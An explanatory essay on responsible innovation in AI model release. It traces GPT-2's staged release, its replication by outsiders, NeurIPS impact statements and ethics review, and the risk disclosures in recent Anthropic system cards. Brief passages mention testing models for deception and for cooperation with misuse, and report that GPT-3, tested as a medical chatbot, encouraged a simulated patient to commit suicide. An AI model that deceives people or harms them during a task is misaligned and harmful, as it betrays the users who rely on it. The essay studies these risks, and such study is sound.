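# Responsible innovation and the release of large language models by AI labs

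## What responsible innovation asks of an AI lab

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a stronger language model, Claude Mythos 5, and published its 319-page *System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at launch. In the announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that beat a recent one published in *Science* and was a hundredth of its size. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with a user's misuse, and referred readers to the system card for the full tests.

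AI companies often cite their ethics analyses as evidence of responsible innovation. An ethics analysis is a developer's published study of the harms its technology may cause, whether as a paper, a section of a paper or a separate report. Responsible innovation is the idea that developers should anticipate the effects of a technology, question their own aims, involve those affected, and change course in response. The idea developed in research policy, in debates over fields such as nanotechnology and climate engineering, and AI companies later adopted it, including DeepMind with its Gopher model in 2021. On launch day, the ethics analysis appears alongside capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more or reports that they can. Publishing the two together does not show whether the ethics analysis influenced what the company built or released.

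### Language models and the decision to publish

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Its developers start with a very large set of arbitrary numbers, run the program over a vast quantity of text, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its guesses, rather than writing the rules by hand. After enough rounds, the program can hold a conversation, translate or write software, all by continuing text. The final numbers are the model's weights. NTIA's *Glossary*, from an agency of the US Commerce Department, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody can simply read off from them what a model will do. Developers have to find out by testing, which is why test results fill so much of a system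 card.

Most scientists publish descriptions of what they study, but AI researchers can publish the thing itself. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, explains that AI scientists build the objects they study, and that other people can use those objects as working machines. The code serves as a kind of lab notebook, and the best description of a model is the model, so researchers ordinarily upload both. This lets colleagues check the results, but it also lets anyone else download the files and adapt them for other purposes. Shevlane writes that AI systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because the field at first treats them as knowledge and not as hazardous machines. Under the conference system, authors can demand a citation once their paper is out, but they cannot stop other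 researchers from using the ideas.

Two principles of the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI, can conflict over model release. One is to restrict access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, and the other is to keep AI research open to all. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) attribute much of the disagreement to different factual beliefs. Some people worry most about malicious users, others about a few wealthy laboratories gaining control of the technology. People also disagree about whether withholding a model helps, since another group may soon build the same thing, though a delay can give defenders time to prepare. If much more dangerous systems are close, it may be worth developing careful habits on models that do not yet need them.

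Researchers disagree about who is responsible for the consequences of a release. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that only about half of natural language processing researchers think professionals should bear responsibility for later misuse of a public system.

Commercial interest makes release decisions harder to judge from outside, because a company that withholds a model for safety also keeps it from competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few labs always publish systems that others can run, and that labs frequently withhold details needed to replicate their work, often for practical and commercial reasons. They want established procedures for publication decisions, partly so that labs cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

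### The four demands

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out the best-known version of responsible innovation in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They wrote about science and technology in general, so their four demands (anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness) need some adapting to apply to an AI lab.

Anticipation means asking systematically which effects are likely, which are merely possible, and what nobody yet knows. A lab would work out who could misuse a model, and whom it could harm in ordinary use, while the design can still change. Whittlestone and Ovadya recommend doing this with outside specialists, such as misinformation experts for research on synthetic media. They also suggest assessing risk at the start of a project, as medical researchers do when they submit proposals to a review board. They concede that this is difficult,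 because much AI research aims at general abilities with no single use to assess. Studying weaker models can help. Solaiman cites research on radicalisation that found GPT-3 significantly more capable than GPT-2 of producing extremist text, and argues for starting such studies before powerful systems arrive.

Reflexivity is the demand that innovators examine their purposes, their assumptions, the limits of their knowledge, and the possibility that other people frame the issue differently. A lab can test thoroughly whether its model writes good phishing emails without ever asking why it is building a larger model or who will profit from it. It may also assume that a rival would build the model anyway. *Design Concept* (2026) applies this demand to individual tech workers, arguing that dominant stories about AI and geopolitics may shape their views. It acknowledges that reflection may be necessary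 for responsible conduct but does not guarantee it.

Inclusion brings people other than experts and funders into decisions about a technology, for example through public dialogues or citizens' juries. Solaiman argues that labs need this because one organisation rarely has all the expertise needed to understand a system's effects, and because the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at large technology companies. Outside testing does not necessarily meet this need. Customers with early access ran their own tests on Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of the June 2026 model, but a customer trying out a product is in a different position from a member of the public who can ask whether, and on what terms, the product should exist.

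Responsiveness is the capacity to change the shape or direction of the work, or to stop it, in response to what the other inquiries find. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten illustrate it with SPICE, a British climate-engineering project whose researchers planned to pump water up a long hose to a tethered balloon. The spray posed little danger, but there was concern about where such research might lead. The funder made the trial conditional on an independent panel's review, then postponed it so that the team could do more work on social questions, and it never took place.

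An AI lab meets this demand only if some finding could have led it to delay the model, restrict it, train it differently or abandon it, and if somebody had the authority to act on that finding. Without that authority, a lab could anticipate, reflect and consult at length and still release exactly what it had planned. People dispute whether a company in competition with others can really give anyone such authority. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) recommends reflection at each stage of a project's life, which leaves more chances to change or stop the project than a review just before launch.

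### Release as a range of options

Releasing a model means making some part of it available to others: the paper, the code, the weights or access to the running system. Solaiman describes a gradient of six levels of release, based on generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. Public debate often reduces the choice to open or closed.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What they can check | What limits misuse |
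|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement or paper | The developer's own account and chosen samples | Outsiders cannot run the model |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller or more restricted versions first | Whatever each stage exposes | Time for research and monitoring between stages |
| Hosted | A website or app that runs on the developer's servers | Answers to their own prompts | The developer can filter requests and bar users |
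| Cloud or API | A connection through which their own software can query the model | Behaviour across many systematic tests | The developer can track activity and cap the number of requests |
| Downloadable | The weights | The model itself, including how it responds to changes | Very little, apart from licence terms and the cost of hardware |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | The training process and data as well as the model | Even less, since others can also rebuild the system |

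Publishing a paper without the model is at the closed end of the release spectrum, but Solaiman counts technical papers and training code among the components that help others replicate a system. A well-funded rival can follow the published method, but outside researchers can't test the model for bias without access to it. Limited access can also reveal more than the developer chose to disclose. Researchers used testing software from the collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's API.

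Solaiman treats access for selected partners as a restriction that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access, rather than as a separate level. The restriction works much better when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then revoke a partner's access. Once partners hold the weights, the developer has to rely on their discretion. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, with the weights to follow, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

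Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly, and safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Its research priorities include tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation, because prevention alone is not enough once the weights are public.

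People who have a model's weights may still be unable to afford the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated the cost of running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally. In a compressed numerical format, the model needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. In its original format, the processors cost about $300,000. Such prices may deter some abusers, but they also shut out many of the academics who might audit the model. Small models cost far less to run. A reduced version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model could run on a personal computer, where no developer can monitor what the user does with it. Ease of use also affects who can use closed models, since a good chat interface opens them to people with no technical skill, including malicious people.

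Solaiman found that developers of language models increasingly closed or limited access from 2019 onwards, and that the most open models mostly had fewer than six billion parameters. Greater risk may explain some of this, but large companies built most of the large models, and they had commercial reasons to keep them closed.

Some recent launches occupy several levels at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release. Anthropic offers Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Whittlestone and Ovadya's simpler scheme, which describes a release by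 what comes out, when, and to whom, suits such cases better than a single scale.

### Six questions for every case

The four demands are too general to determine on their own whether a company met them. Asking the same six factual questions about each release makes the cases easier to compare.

1. Who wrote the analysis? The developer's employees know the model best and work for the company that wants to launch it. Outside authors have more independence but need access and the freedom to publish. A newer possibility appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which includes a review of the company's misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own AI.

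2. When did it begin, relative to training? Work that starts before training can influence the data, the design or the decision to train at all. Work that starts afterwards can affect only safeguards and release. A shared publication date settles nothing here. The same *Risk Report* has a section on review before internal deployment, a checkpoint that comes earlier than public launch but not necessarily early enough to affect training.

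3. Could it change the decision? A reader needs to know what result would have delayed or restricted the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached the higher of two biology thresholds, but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have done so. Thresholds can move, too. Anthropic's August report lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a fair judgement has to consider who may revise the limits as well as who measures against them.

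4. What did it leave out? Developers omit material for security, for privacy and to protect trade secrets. For all the length of the June 2026 system card, *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, listed the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. An outsider therefore could not inspect the data for the sources of a bias, however many test results the card contained.

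5. What did the company release? The answer has to name the components, the recipients and the dates. An analysis may also discuss dangers that the chosen form of release does not create. Easy removal of safeguards, for instance, is a pressing problem for downloadable weights and hardly one for a paper.

6. What did critics say afterwards? Outsiders can test a developer's conclusions against evidence from elsewhere. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's finding that the November model had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, and cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He published two days after the launch, when the model was already on sale.

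## GPT-2, 2019: releasing a language model in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory then still run as a non-profit, announced a language model called GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, explained that the model had been trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do some rudimentary translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, although OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz.

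GPT-2 came in four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI released a technical paper and only the smallest version. It withheld the other weights, the training data and the training code for fear that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. At first it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. As Shevlane points out, the company did not describe its plan as a staged release until May.

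| Date in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from the larger versions and a basic detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with partners, and a report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The code and weights of the full model, and an updated report |

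OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

In November OpenAI said that publishing the full model would help people detect text written by GPT-2. Other groups had released larger models since August, but the company had kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release. By November, withholding the full model would have protected very little, and a senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to release it.

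### How OpenAI decided

OpenAI was considering restrictions on publication before it had developed GPT-2. In 2018 several of its staff worked with academics from Oxford and Cambridge on a report about malicious uses of AI, in which they asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. In its charter, published the same year, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

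OpenAI's staff formed their view of GPT-2 mostly by playing with it. Cameron told Shevlane that colleagues had urged the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and the quality startled him. He posted samples for his colleagues and noted how many attempts each had taken, to avoid exaggerating. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related model and listed writing "realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and wanted to set the terms of the discussion first.

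Cameron and a colleague from the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, both said the decision was partly symbolic. Cameron expected rapid progress, and thought that if people in the field did not practise restraint while it "will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready when restraint mattered.

Judged by the six questions, OpenAI's analysis began fairly early, while the model was still in training, but it was informal and affected only the release. The systematic research came later. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, Cameron was alarmed when a colleague pointed out that the team had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. A precaution does not need complete evidence, but OpenAI could not present its February decision as the result of a risk study.

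This account relies heavily on a few OpenAI employees, who had reason to describe their decision favourably. Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, but most of the researchers he emailed never replied. He suspects that those who replied were unusually interested in risk or publication, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments people made than of how many people held each view.

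### What OpenAI learned between releases

Irene Solaiman, who later devised the gradient of release levels, was first author of OpenAI's report on the staged release. She and her co-authors sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources: amateurs with little of either, people capable of building a malicious product, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI staff monitored online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside institutions studied the larger versions under contract. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could exploit it, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output.

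In its August update, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in the Cornell study judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, to imitate a disinformation team. The 72% figure therefore reflects a person and a model working together, which is probably the more realistic threat, but it overstates what GPT-2 could do on its own.

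OpenAI's research suggested that automatic detectors were accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percentage terms, and did worse on models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular kind of text. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The gap matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose a social network checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, with a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in every six accusations are false. At 99.9% accuracy, the false accusations fall to 990, or about one in eleven.

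OpenAI wrote that findings like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. In the same post, it released the 774-million-parameter version and said it planned to publish the full model within a few months. It added that a partner's findings, or misuse of the new version, might change that plan, but it did not specify what result from Cornell or Middlebury, or how much misuse, would have stopped the release.

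OpenAI found little misuse. Shevlane describes the tone of the final report as cautiously optimistic, because the machine-written disinformation people feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. This was useful evidence against the most alarming prediction, that publishing even a modest model would quickly flood the internet with fake text. It was much weaker evidence about the full model, which the public did not have during the monitoring. The 774-million-parameter version had been available for only eleven weeks when OpenAI published the full model. Forum monitoring is also more likely to catch amateurs who discuss their plans openly than government propagandists, who have no reason to do so. Some misuse could also have gone unnoticed because nobody could reliably detect GPT-2's writing.

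Shevlane reads staged release as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread too widely to reverse. Collingridge described the dilemma in a 1980 book on the control of technology. Releasing a weak version first should let people learn about the technology's effects sooner and slow its spread. The method works only if the weak version attracts the same kinds of misuse as the strong one. If abusers ignore the weak version because its text is too poor, the lack of misuse is no evidence of how they will treat the strong one.

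The analysis was also narrow. Language models can sort and search text as well as write it, which makes them useful for surveillance. Shevlane argues that staged release drew attention away from such uses, because withholding a model only helps if it is clearly better than what people can already download. GPT-2 was clearly better at writing text, but Google's freely available BERT was about as good at classifying it.

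### The dispute over "too dangerous to release"

Newspapers reported that AI research had become too dangerous to release, a phrase that came back in 2026 when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers saw the staged release as a deliberate bid for media attention and a threat to academic openness. People in AI policy and governance mostly welcomed the effort to develop publication norms, even if they did not think this model especially risky.

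Much of the researchers' anger was about journalists, some of whom had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could. Shevlane quotes one researcher who accused OpenAI of using the media "to hype up your language model" while many other groups worked on the same topic. University researchers already resented the publicity that industrial labs received. A lab that calls its model dangerous because nobody has built anything like it is also claiming a breakthrough, so its warning is hard to distinguish from advertising. OpenAI was raising capital that year as it moved away from its non-profit structure, which added to the suspicion.

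Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, conceded in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that outsiders could not rule out influence and money as the company's main motive for limiting GPT-2's release. He believed OpenAI largely because he knew the people involved, which is a poor reason for anyone who doesn't know them to believe it. His better argument was that researchers needed to discuss the risk of disinformation whether or not OpenAI also wanted publicity, because a program that could write unlimited persuasive text would let small groups run large disinformation campaigns. He suggested a safety checklist for papers and a workshop at a major conference.

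The fullest case for publishing the model was *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), by Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that governments have to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang expected the public to become sceptical of text in the same way.

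He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In the sample OpenAI showcased, the unicorns have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next, even though OpenAI had chosen both the prompt and the best of several attempts. He later had to weaken this point after one of GPT-2's developers told him that his link went to the wrong set of raw samples and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the showcased one. Regardless of GPT-2's quality, he feared that other labs would harm science by copying OpenAI's secrecy and ending the field's habit of sharing code.

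In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Stanford student Eric Zelikman replied that the comparison with Photoshop failed because people use pictures mainly to reinforce what they say in words, and have no similar fallback if they stop trusting words. He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, which requires only short comments. An earlier campaign during an American dispute over internet regulation was detectable because its fake comments all followed nearly the same format, but a language model could make each comment different. Zelikman considered how people might adapt, such as by verifying every user's identity or trusting only a small circle, and concluded that the internet would lose something valuable in each case.

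The two sides also measured GPT-2's novelty differently. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Lower scores are better. One critic joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the record on a set of Wikipedia articles by just 0.8, "So it's dangerous now." Zelikman gave the scores as 17.48 for GPT-2 and 18.3 for the previous best. But he also cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage, on which GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the previous best was 99. People score between 1 and 2. LAMBADA is more relevant because OpenAI was worried about coherent long text, and the result makes the critics' claim that GPT-2 was "nothing new" hard to defend. The critics were right that OpenAI had achieved this mainly by using more data and computing power, which meant that others could do the same.

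Zelikman accepted this, and predicted that somebody would put an equivalent model online within a few months. He still defended withholding GPT-2, as low-stakes practice for harder cases to come and as a way to get lawmakers' attention. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. They disagreed more about whether public awareness is an adequate defence against fake text than about timing.

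In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) set out the argument for release but remained undecided. He estimated that copying the model would cost up to about $100,000. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that, but a small organisation trying to build defences could not, so withholding the model might hinder defenders more than attackers. But withholding it would also give everyone a couple of months to prepare. Howard compared this with computer security, where people who find a flaw are supposed to warn those at risk before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that custom. Since the attackers he feared most could train their own model, the delay would help only if defenders used it.

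### Replication by outsiders

OpenAI could control only the release of its own weights. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's restraint delayed the public availability of a comparable model by four to seven months.

The first rival model, Grover, came in late May from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. It was designed to write fake news, and human judges found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Like OpenAI, Grover's developers kept the largest version off the internet, but they published their training code and sent the full model to researchers who asked for it by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, said that OpenAI had offered his group only restricted access to GPT-2, without the weights, which was not enough for their research. So the group built its own model, and showed that an adapted version could detect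 Grover's text.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing power donated by Google. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's warnings had made the project more attractive, because it was "much cooler to do something scary". OpenAI's head of policy called him and described how propagandists might use the model, but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that its staged release was an early step towards the norms of caution that the field would need for more dangerous systems. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. He saw a small chance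 that the episode would become a case study, and did not want to be known as the first person to break the norm. His model later turned out to be considerably worse than he had believed.

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University published one. It performed slightly worse than OpenAI's full-size model on most tests, but better than anything OpenAI had released. The students had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted on variations, and one of them thought that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. They had emailed GPT-2's developers with technical questions and received no answer. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model whose users could specify the style of the text. Salesforce had first consulted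 the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and non-profits together. The Grover team then published its largest version too, arguing that similar models were already public.

All these projects ran on Google's cloud computers. Google was competing with the chip maker NVIDIA, and papers about large models trained on Google's hardware were good marketing. One of the Brown students recalled that the Google team was happy to help but wanted the students to release the model quietly. NVIDIA published code that made it easier to train such models on its chips. Two of the suppliers that any large model depended on therefore had a commercial reason to make replication easier.

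Unlike the students, other companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs released no model larger than OpenAI had, although AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated. NVIDIA did not release the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model, and in early 2020 Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter model. Cameron attributed both decisions to the concerns that GPT-2 had raised, and NVIDIA's also to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane thinks companies found restraint easier than universities did because they review papers before publication and employ policy staff and lawyers who worry about the consequences. If he is right, OpenAI changed behaviour mainly where a scandal would have been damaging.

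A single lab can therefore delay replication, and the length of the delay depends on how much it costs to copy the model and how many people can afford to. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in a paper in May 2020, with more than a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-2, which put replication out of reach for most outsiders. The following month it offered access through an API. Robin told Shevlane that this was a way to follow up on "unfinished business from GPT-2", since outside researchers could now study the model without receiving its weights. The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product, so the company began to earn money from the same restriction that it justified on safety grounds.

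## Shared rules for publishing: NeurIPS and the Partnership on AI, 2020–2022

OpenAI decided alone how to publish GPT-2, and other laboratories chose for themselves whether to follow its example. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, began requiring every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement discussing the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes the organisers' hope that researchers would consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

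### How ethics review worked

NeurIPS also began an ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns. If a flagged paper also had strong technical reviews, the organisers passed it to a pool of ethics advisers. A poor impact statement alone was not grounds for rejection, but the advisers' concerns could lead to rejection or to conditions, such as rewriting the statement or removing a problematic dataset.

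| Year | Papers flagged or referred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 referred, from more than 9,400 submissions | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 flagged, from 9,122 | 1 rejected on ethical grounds, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 474 flagged, from 10,858 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 dataset papers |

A change of procedure partly explains the jump after 2020. From 2021 the ethics reviewers looked at every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds, because the organisers wanted to educate authors rather than police them. All eight papers accepted on conditions in 2021 eventually appeared. A separate datasets track, which joined the process late, rejected one more paper, partly for ethical reasons.

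So few rejections might mean that few papers were harmful, or that reviewers missed the harmful ones. An experiment at the 2021 conference supports the second explanation. NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced less than one match, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it. The organisers resorted to searching submissions for keywords to find papers on surveillance and face generation that reviewers had missed.

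The ethics reviewers also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that two of them read, with one seeing an ethical issue and the other seeing none. A year later, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported that people were still asking whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a sound paper, although the conference had already done so.

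### What researchers wrote

The 2020 statements are an unusually complete record of what AI researchers write when a conference requires them to discuss the consequences of their work. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words and the median was 138, and the shortest said only "Not applicable".

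Authors opted out of the exercise in about 10% of papers, 185 in all. The researchers assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones themselves. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The share would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements and 11% if they had counted them all, so their judgement calls made little difference. The field of research mattered far more. Authors opted out in a quarter of theory papers, compared with 2% of papers on applications.

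Measuring whether authors favoured good news was harder. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive", which appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. Words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. Counting words is a crude method, as they acknowledge, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without calling it positive. But when Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements more closely and analysed their themes, they also found signs that authors favoured good news. Some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly. The most common concerns in that sample were bias (24% of statements), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), while only 6% discussed labour.

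The opt-out figures do not show that company researchers were more evasive than academics, even though their employers have products to protect. Opt-outs made up 11% of papers with only academic authors, 7% of those with only industry authors, and 9% of those with both. The industry figure rests on eight opt-outs among 122 papers, too few to show that companies did better. The two groups also overlap heavily, as about a third of the papers had authors from both. Longer statements are not necessarily franker, either. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that longer statements from American companies could reflect good faith or ethics washing, the use of ethical language to gain trust without changing conduct.

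*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed NeurIPS authors about their broader impact statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues, just under half had spent less than an hour on the statement. Only 16% had asked anyone outside for help. NeurIPS had set no standard of quality and gave little guidance, so authors facing a deadline had no strong reason to write more than a few sentences.

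### GPT-3's impact statement

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It alone raised the average for the 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340. The paper also won one of the conference's Best Paper Awards. Several of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis, and the paper credited them by name for the work on fairness and threats. They had the expertise and time that most NeurIPS authors lacked, but they were assessing their own team's model.

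The statement covered misuse, bias and energy use. It listed possible misuses, including disinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. OpenAI had found little misuse since GPT-2, but its researchers expected malicious groups to take more interest once language models became more consistent and easier to steer.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 for bias using prompts about gender, race and religion. GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of the 388 occupations tested with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared with Islam more often than with other religions. The paper also compared the large amount of energy needed to train the model with the small amount needed to use it, about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for a hundred pages of text.

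These findings about OpenAI's own model were specific and unflattering, and went far beyond what NeurIPS required. But the researchers could produce them only after training the model, too late to influence the training data. They called their analysis preliminary and had no general remedy for the biases they found. They also did not say what result would have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-3, or discuss who should be able to use it and on what terms.

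OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, months before the conference, and gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would fund its research, smaller businesses could not run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. Only the last reason has much to do with the impact statement, which lists possible abuses. That list is a good reason for OpenAI to keep the weights on its own servers, but it is equally compatible with a longer delay or with giving access only to independent auditors. The statement therefore supports OpenAI's choice of an API over open weights much better than its decision to launch a product that summer.

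NeurIPS could not have changed that decision. The conference controls only which papers it accepts, and the GPT-3 paper was already public before the reviewers had finished. If they had rejected it, OpenAI would not have won a prize for the paper, but it would still have kept its customers.

OpenAI later argued that it had learned far more about misuse by deploying its models than it could have from research alone. The abuse it found "often comes in different forms than we feared most", and included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. This supports the case for learning from limited access, though it also shows how little OpenAI had anticipated, despite careful forecasting. Outsiders found other problems that did not depend on malicious use. In October 2020, a group testing GPT-3 as a medical chatbot reported that it had encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide.

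### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. On the new checklist, which covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics, authors reported whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The organisers wrote that answering no was "not a grounds for rejection", and they told reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms.

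The checklist removed some of the confusion of 2020, when authors had disagreed about whether they were supposed to describe benefits, harms or merely the effects on their own field. It also brought the discussion of harms under the page limit, from which the 2020 statement had been exempt. NeurIPS added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it for societal impacts, but they could use it for another experiment instead. Ashurst and colleagues point out that a separate statement had the drawback of keeping ethical reflection apart from the research. Spreading the discussion through the paper makes it possible to integrate the two, but it also makes their study harder to repeat.

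In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but no section on broader impacts. Authors should consider harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. Under the code of ethics that the conference adopted in 2023, developers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards for controlled use. Ethics reviewers only advise, but the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare and reserved for gross violations, and says that it has invited the authors concerned to revise and resubmit.

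### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Conference reviewers see a paper after the research is finished. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) also addressed people who could act earlier. It made two recommendations each for researchers, research leaders and conferences.

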